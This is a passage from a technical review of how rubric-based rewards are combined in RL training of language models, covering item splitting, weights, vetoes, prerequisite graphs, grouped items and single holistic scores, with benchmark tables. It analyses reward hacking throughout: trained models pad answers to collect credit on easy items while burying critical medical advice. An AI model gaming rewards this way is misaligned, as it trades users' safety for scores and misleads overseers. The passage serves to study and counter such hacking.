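| Compound item, half-met answer passes 28% of the time | 0 | 0.074 |
| Compound item, half-met answer passes 50% of the time | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| Compound item, half-met answer passes 80% of the time | 0.065 | 0.009 |
| Two separate items | 0.066 | 0.066 |

Splitting the requirement into an easy half and a hard half raises the reward for the hard half if the judge passes half-met answers more than about 35% of the time. With the most lenient judge, that reward rises sevenfold, while the reward for the easy half barely changes. With the strictest judge, the reward for the hard half falls slightly, and the easy half earns a reward for the first time. Splitting also raises the topic's share of the checklist from one eighth to two ninths, unless each half gets half the original weight.

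Repeated splitting can produce long lists of easy, overlapping items. Yang and colleagues show a 16-item training checklist for a question about the ages at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three items give credit for saying that the injury becomes rare in older children, and one of those requires a separate section on the upper age limit. Another item requires the answer to use each of two names for the injury at least twice. A model can earn reward on several items by restating one fact under different headings.

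Such overlap weakens Rubric Dropout too. If three items reward the same statement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear in only one update out of eight. Yang and colleagues tested a version that groups items with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across all six combinations of subject and model size. However, the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two 4B medical runs with ordinary dropout, and averaging both runs of each version reduces it to less than 1 point.

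Splitting also helps only with compound items and claims that lack a required reason, which together account for about 53% of the wrong credits that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted. In the rest, the judge inferred a single claim or matched it too loosely, so the item needs more exact wording. *MetaRubric* gives the example of changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Better wording may not be enough. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B from the start on the final, revised checklists, it scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO.

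Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for loose items before training starts. In one of their examples, a response explains mathematical convergence wrongly but earns full reward because the item doesn't specify what a correct definition contains. To find such items, one language model writes a response that passes the whole checklist despite a serious defect, and another revises the checklist to catch the defect. Each item must test one requirement and not overlap with the others, so that a response can fail it while meeting the rest. The method accepts a revision if a reviewing model approves it and the defective response now fails at least one item. If the score is an average over a long checklist, failing only one item lowers it only slightly.

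## Ways of combining verdicts between the average and all-or-nothing

Suppose the checklist for "My baby has a fever" has six items. The critical one requires the answer to make clear when the baby needs urgent care. The five easy ones cover fluids, light clothing, common causes of fever, a second temperature reading, and advice to watch for changes. A padded answer meets all five easy items but misses the critical one. A focused answer meets only the critical item and the last two easy ones.

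The average gives the padded answer 5/6 and the focused answer 3/6, so the answer that could harm the baby scores higher. The all-or-nothing rule gives both 0. Several rules fall between these two, and most of them make credit for the easy items depend on the critical one.

### Weights

The simplest change is to give the critical item a larger weight w and leave the easy items at 1:

```
padded answer  = 5 / (w + 5)
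focused answer = (w + 2) / (w + 5)
```

The focused answer scores higher once w exceeds 3. An answer that meets only the critical item needs a w above 5 to beat the padded one, which gives the critical item more than half of the total weight. Published weights are often smaller. *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives explicit rules a weight of 2 and general quality principles a weight of 1. With that ratio, the padded answer still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.57. With the weights in *Rubrics as Rewards*, 1.0 for essential items and 0.3 for optional ones, the focused answer scores slightly higher, 0.64 to 0.60.

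Training can require a larger weight than these comparisons suggest. With the rates from the earlier eight-item example and a perfect judge, padding gains 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points on the easy items and loses 0.4 × w on the critical one, so it raises the expected reward if w is below 6.25. With an imperfect judge, an item's effective weight is its weight times its alpha. If alpha is 0.3 for the critical item and 0.9 for the easy ones, w must exceed 18.75 for padding to lower the expected reward.

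Such weights give up most of the noise reduction from averaging. If errors are independent and have equal variance, six items with a critical weight of 6.25 reduce noise only as much as 2.9 equally weighted items would, and with a critical weight of 18.75, only as much as 1.6. The reward is then close to a single verdict on the item the judge handles worst.

GRPO also limits the effect of giving a critical item more weight. When every response in a group misses that item, the weight only divides all the rewards by the same number, and GRPO cancels that division. The easy items then determine the whole update, as they would without the weight. With groups of eight, this happens in 66% of groups if the model meets the critical item 5% of the time, but almost never if it meets the item half the time.

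The evidence for weighting items is weak. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weights of critical items, appropriateness ended at 25.3, compared with 26.0 for the original weights. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the importance labels from their medical checklists raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential items gave a score of 34.9%, so the less important items carry useful information. The difficulty is using them without letting them substitute for the critical one.

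### Vetoes

A veto cancels the credit for everything else when a response fails a particular item. With the critical item as the veto, the rule is

```
reward = share of items met × verdict on the critical item (1 or 0)
```

The padded answer now gets 0, and the focused one keeps its 0.50. If every response in a group misses the critical item, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that group, whereas under a weighted sum it would learn to pad its answers.

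*CARE* (2026) uses this formula with a special class of items meant to block reward hacking. It multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdicts on those items, so one violation reduces the reward to zero. The paper cites earlier work with similar vetoes, including a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, who wrote *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* that year. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, gives weighted partial credit for positive items and cancels that credit if the response contains a confirmed error from a list of pitfalls.

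But a veto gives a single verdict a great deal of power. Suppose a group contains two complete answers and two focused ones, and the judge wrongly fails one of the complete answers on the critical item:

| Answer | Average reward | Advantage | Reward with veto | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, judged correctly | 1 | +1.35 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Complete, critical item wrongly failed | 0.83 | +0.58 | 0 | −1.41 |
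| Focused (two answers) | 0.50 | −0.96 | 0.50 | 0 |

The misjudged answer is perfect. The update still encourages it under the average, but under the veto the update discourages it more than any other answer in the group.

If the judge had the item-level sensitivity that Dash and colleagues measured for GPT-OSS-20B, it would wrongly veto 13% of complete answers, and the standard deviation of a complete answer's reward would rise from 0.14 to 0.32. With three veto items and independent errors, a third of complete answers would lose all their reward. At the same model's false-pass rate, 28% of padded answers would escape the veto, and if the judge always accepts a buried warning, the veto never takes effect. Vetoes therefore suit a few items that the judge can check reliably, and the critical item may not be one of them.

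### Prerequisites

A checklist can also specify which items depend on which others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two kinds of example. Credit for using evidence well should shrink if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply mainly when the answer gives clinical advice. (This is a different team from the Lv and colleagues who flipped rewards on mathematics questions.) The paper calls it false credit propagation when a credit or penalty counts even though its condition doesn't hold. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistake. If an answer cites evidence skilfully in support of a false claim, a yes on the evidence item is correct but misleading.

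Their method, GEAR, first has a language model draw a graph of such dependencies from the prompt and its checklist. The graph stays fixed for all responses. The judge then scores each item between 0 and 1, and GEAR reduces an item's score when the items it depends on are in doubt:

```
adjusted score = judge's score × product over prerequisites of [ q + (1 − q) × lambda ]
```

Here q is the adjusted score of the prerequisite, and lambda is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set lambda to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether an item applies at all. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. If lambda is 1, this is the plain weighted sum. If lambda is 0 and verdicts are yes/no, a failed prerequisite sets the scores of its dependent items to zero, which the paper calls hard gating.

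If the critical item is a strong prerequisite for the five easy ones, GEAR leaves each easy item in the padded answer with 0.2 of its credit, and the answer scores 1/6 instead of 5/6. The focused answer still scores 0.50. GEAR also penalizes an answer less than a veto does when the judge is unsure. Suppose a complete answer gets only 0.4 on the critical item. Hard gating counts that as a no and gives the answer 0. GEAR multiplies each easy item by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, for a reward of 0.50, which is still much lower than the 0.90 from the plain sum.

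Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal prompts, changing only the way of combining the scores. The table shows the mean score over the three benchmarks, from three runs each:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Prerequisites written into the items, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
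| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than ignoring the dependencies. In 300 human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the credit that an answer deserved for items whose prerequisites held, while hard gating kept 23%. Errors in the dependency graph add to the judge's. Two people checked 180 of the graph's dependencies and judged 91.7% of them valid, so about one in twelve could wrongly cancel credit.

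In the third row, the condition is written into each dependent item, so that the item requires both good use of evidence and correct facts. This achieved more than half of GEAR's improvement with an ordinary sum. On HealthBench, a graph with shuffled connections scored 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7, so it matters which items depend on which.

The benchmarks also use checklists, so higher scores show better coverage but not necessarily better decisions. GEAR's lead is still surprising, because HealthBench adds up weighted items, which should have favored training on a plain sum. GEAR may have done better because the judge had wrongly given much of the credit that GEAR removes. It also led when GPT-4.1 graded the medical answers with HealthBench's official method, scoring 61.5 against 55.2 for the plain sum. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's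 in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they judged how well the answers fit the checklist, not whether the medicine or law was correct.

### Groups of items that must hold together

ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, needs no graph. Before training, a language model sorts the checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of the task. In medical triage, these phases are ruling out emergencies, working out the cause, and deciding what to do next. A group earns credit only if all its items hold, and its weight is the sum of their weights:

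```
reward = (sum of the weights of groups in which every item holds) / (total weight)
```

In the baby's fever example, the items could be split into two groups, each with half the weight. One would contain the critical item, the second temperature reading and the advice to watch for changes, and the other would contain the fluids, the clothing and the causes. The focused answer completes only the first group and the padded answer only the second, so both earn 0.50 and the padded answer loses its lead. Giving the critical item a weight of 3 would then put the focused answer ahead, 0.63 to 0.38, whereas the same weight under a plain sum only produces a tie.

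Grouping also changes what each item is worth. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the model's chances of meeting the three items in a group, and assume they are independent. The group then holds with probability p1 × p2 × p3. If training raises p1 by a small amount d, that probability rises by d × p2 × p3, so

```
gain in expected reward = (group's share of the weight) × d × p2 × p3
```

Improving on an item therefore raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the model meets the other items in its group. If the model meets the critical item 10% of the time and each of the other two items in its group 90% of the time, a small rise in the chance of meeting one of the easy items adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 times that rise. The same rise for the critical item adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 times the rise, nine times as much. Under the average, either would add 0.167 times the rise.

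The next table gives the expected reward for several kinds of answer, with a perfect judge and independent items:

| Answers | Critical item met | Each easy item met | Average | Critical weight 5 | Veto | Two groups | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Long, decision buried | 10% | 90% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Long, decision as clear as before | 50% | 90% | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

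Only the veto makes burying the decision worse than giving a short answer. With two groups, burying it still raises the reward, because the group about home care doesn't depend on the decision. But among long answers, keeping the decision clear raises the reward by 0.16 under grouping, compared with 0.07 under the average.

The real checklists have the same limitation. In the earlier car accident example, an answer that misses any one item about recognising an emergency now loses that group's entire weight, but it can still earn the other three quarters of the reward.

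ProRubric adds a failure clause to each group. The clause names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. This covers harm that no item mentions. In the car accident example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

In ProRubric, the language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending in the failure clause, and the judge returns one verdict per paragraph. Because there are no separate verdicts to multiply, this avoids the compounded errors that make an all-or-nothing reward reject complete responses. But each paragraph is also a large compound item, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges are too lenient on such items. When the researchers edited answers to meet an item only in part, the reward rose by 3.3 points under ProRubric and 2.2 under the plain sum, so the judge doesn't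 apply the "all items" rule strictly.

### What grouping changed in training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical prompts with several versions of the reward. In the verbatim version, the judge sees the original items in ProRubric's groups, with an instruction that all must hold. The graded version lets the judge give each group 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. The single-group version rewrites the entire checklist as one paragraph. All trained scores are means over three runs:

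| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Plain weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Verbatim groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with graded credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
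| Whole checklist, one score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Every rule that does not add up single items beats the plain sum by at least 8.5 points, and none scores close to the untrained model. The differences among these rules are small compared with the variation between runs, since ProRubric's three runs scored 39.8, 36.2 and 34.5. The failure clauses added 2.3 points on average and helped in all three paired runs, though this test removed only sentences with explicit failure wording.

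When all the checklist items are in a single group, the reward is all-or-nothing and depends on one verdict. About two thirds of the sets of eight responses got identical rewards, which gave GRPO nothing to learn from. Appropriateness still matched ProRubric's, but coverage was 1.5 points lower. Rewards differed in roughly a third of the sets, which suggests that the judge was reading the paragraph generously, because a model would rarely satisfy 30 items at once.

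ProRubric mostly delays the decline in appropriateness. In a repeat of the training, scored on 300 prompts, appropriateness started at 55.8. After 50 updates it was 50.3 with ProRubric and 35.9 with the plain sum, and after 300 it was 35.3 and 23.8. A moderate KL penalty, which keeps the model near its starting point, slowed the decline much more with ProRubric than with the plain sum. With a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric ended at 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, with answers of 4,900 characters, while the plain sum ended at 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage. ProRubric with this penalty kept most of the original appropriateness and gained some coverage, but the model trained to imitate RubricHub's example answers scored higher on both.

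DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's paragraphs and scored appropriateness, which could have favoured the method. Using a different writer lowered the score only from 39.8 to 38.1 in one run. But when GPT-5.6-luna did the scoring, the order changed slightly, with the plain sum at 14.4, ProRubric at 20.3, whole-checklist scoring at 21.6 and verbatim groups at 22.4. Grouping beat the plain sum under both judges, but ProRubric's rewriting beat verbatim groups only under DeepSeek. When the judges compared medical answers without a checklist, DeepSeek chose ProRubric's over the untrained model's 132 to 64, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's 162 to 40.

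Grouping does worse than a plain sum when a question calls for breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers a scientific literature, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the plain sum scored 62.9.

### One score for the whole checklist

The judge can also read all the items together and return a single score for the response. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation and the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In the implicit version, the judge sees each item's importance in words, such as "essential", and rates the response from 1 to 10. Because no formula combines the items, a careful judge might give the padded answer a 3 and the focused one a 7, while a careless judge might give them an 8 and a 5.

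Gunjal and colleagues compared a single overall score with a weighted sum of separate verdicts, using the same checklists on medical and scientific prompts. The single score gave the best results overall. A later version of their paper reports that it beat a plain rating without a checklist by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. They say fixed weighted sums offer more control but may be brittle. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the single score's lead could come from fitting that judge's preferences. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of separate verdicts, because the version that uses them also uses hand-set weights.

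Another of their experiments suggests that a checklist might help by showing the judge what to look for, even when nobody adds up its items. Judges of every size more often gave the higher rating to the better of two medical answers when they had the checklist, and small judges improved the most.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with a different test judge and found the 36.7 in the table above, level with ProRubric. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the single score reached 47.6, ProRubric 45.8 and the plain sum 29.5, but the untrained model had 62.5. The results varied by subject. These are appropriateness scores for one training run per subject, on 200 prompts each:

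| Reward | Dialogue | Science | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.6 | 52.2 | 38.9 |
| Plain weighted sum | 38.2 | 41.0 | 58.4 |
| Verbatim groups | 45.9 | 43.6 | 59.9 |
| ProRubric | 44.9 | 51.0 | 64.1 |
| Whole checklist, one score | 43.8 | 44.2 | 66.0 |

In science, the single score led the plain sum by 3.2 points in this run, but two further runs scored lower, at 42.8 and 41.5. Grouping the items verbatim gained little there too, as did rewriting them one by one but still summing them. ProRubric, which groups and rewrites the items, gained an average of 7.5 points over three runs. The researchers suggest that science items require whole derivations and that a long list of them overloads the judge. They didn't test this directly, but it would explain why a shorter description helps.

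A single score is harder to trace to specific items. If an answer gets 6 out of 10, nobody can tell whether the judge overlooked a failure on the critical item, noticed it but didn't penalize it, or marked the answer down for style. Researchers can't measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each item, correct for them, or find an item that every response fails. The exploitation rate used by Mahmoud and colleagues also needs separate verdicts, because it counts newly credited items. The judge weights the items implicitly, so replacing it changes the weights without anyone editing them. ProRubric keeps part of the item-level information, since its verdicts show which phase of the task failed.

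Yu and colleagues have the judge read the whole list in one pass but return a verdict on each item. They then add up the verdicts with fixed weights. The reward can still be traced to individual items, but each easy item again earns a fixed reward.

### Strictness, or no fixed reward for each item

In the medical results, stricter rules did not do better. Graded credit did as well as yes/no credit, and a single score on a ten-point scale did as well as groups of items that must all be met. In the experiments by Lv and colleagues, a softened dependency did much better than a hard one. ProRubric explicitly does not claim that a strict rule is better. It argues that the successful versions are alike in that none scores an item alone and adds it to a total.

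Their edits to the untrained model's medical answers point the same way. The figures are changes in the reward on a 100-point scale, and the first column repeats results given earlier:

| Edit | Plain sum | Verbatim groups | ProRubric | Whole checklist, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
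| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The single score penalises the needless test even though it uses the same checklist as the plain sum, with no failure clauses. When the judge rates the answer as a whole, it seems to apply its own standard for a good answer. That helps if the standard is sound, but it also brings back the kind of judgment that checklists were meant to make explicit. Deleting the key advice lowers the score by at most 2.2 points under any of the rules, so even the better rewards do little to encourage the model to keep it.

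Adding up separate items can still work well when the items are reliable and all of them matter. *Rubric as Reward*, a different paper from Rubrics as Rewards, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic problems with GRPO. Scoring the answer, the validity of the steps and the format separately, all by machine, produced higher accuracy than combining the same signals into one. The best version solved 51.8% of 166 test problems, 6.6 percentage points (about 11 problems) more than the baseline. A program that checks proof steps can't count a passing mention as a valid inference, so the model had fewer chances to earn the easy points that distorted the medical training.

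Lv and colleagues' results also show that a sum isn't always the problem. GEAR and the version with prerequisites written into the wording both still add up items, yet both beat the plain sum. In both, as in grouping and whole-checklist scoring, the credit for one part of an answer depends on other parts. The evidence for that dependence is clearer than the evidence for strictness. But Lv and colleagues measured checklist scores rather than appropriateness, and none of these studies tested a veto on the critical item against appropriateness. The fever example suggests that such a veto would be the most direct protection if the judge could apply it reliably.
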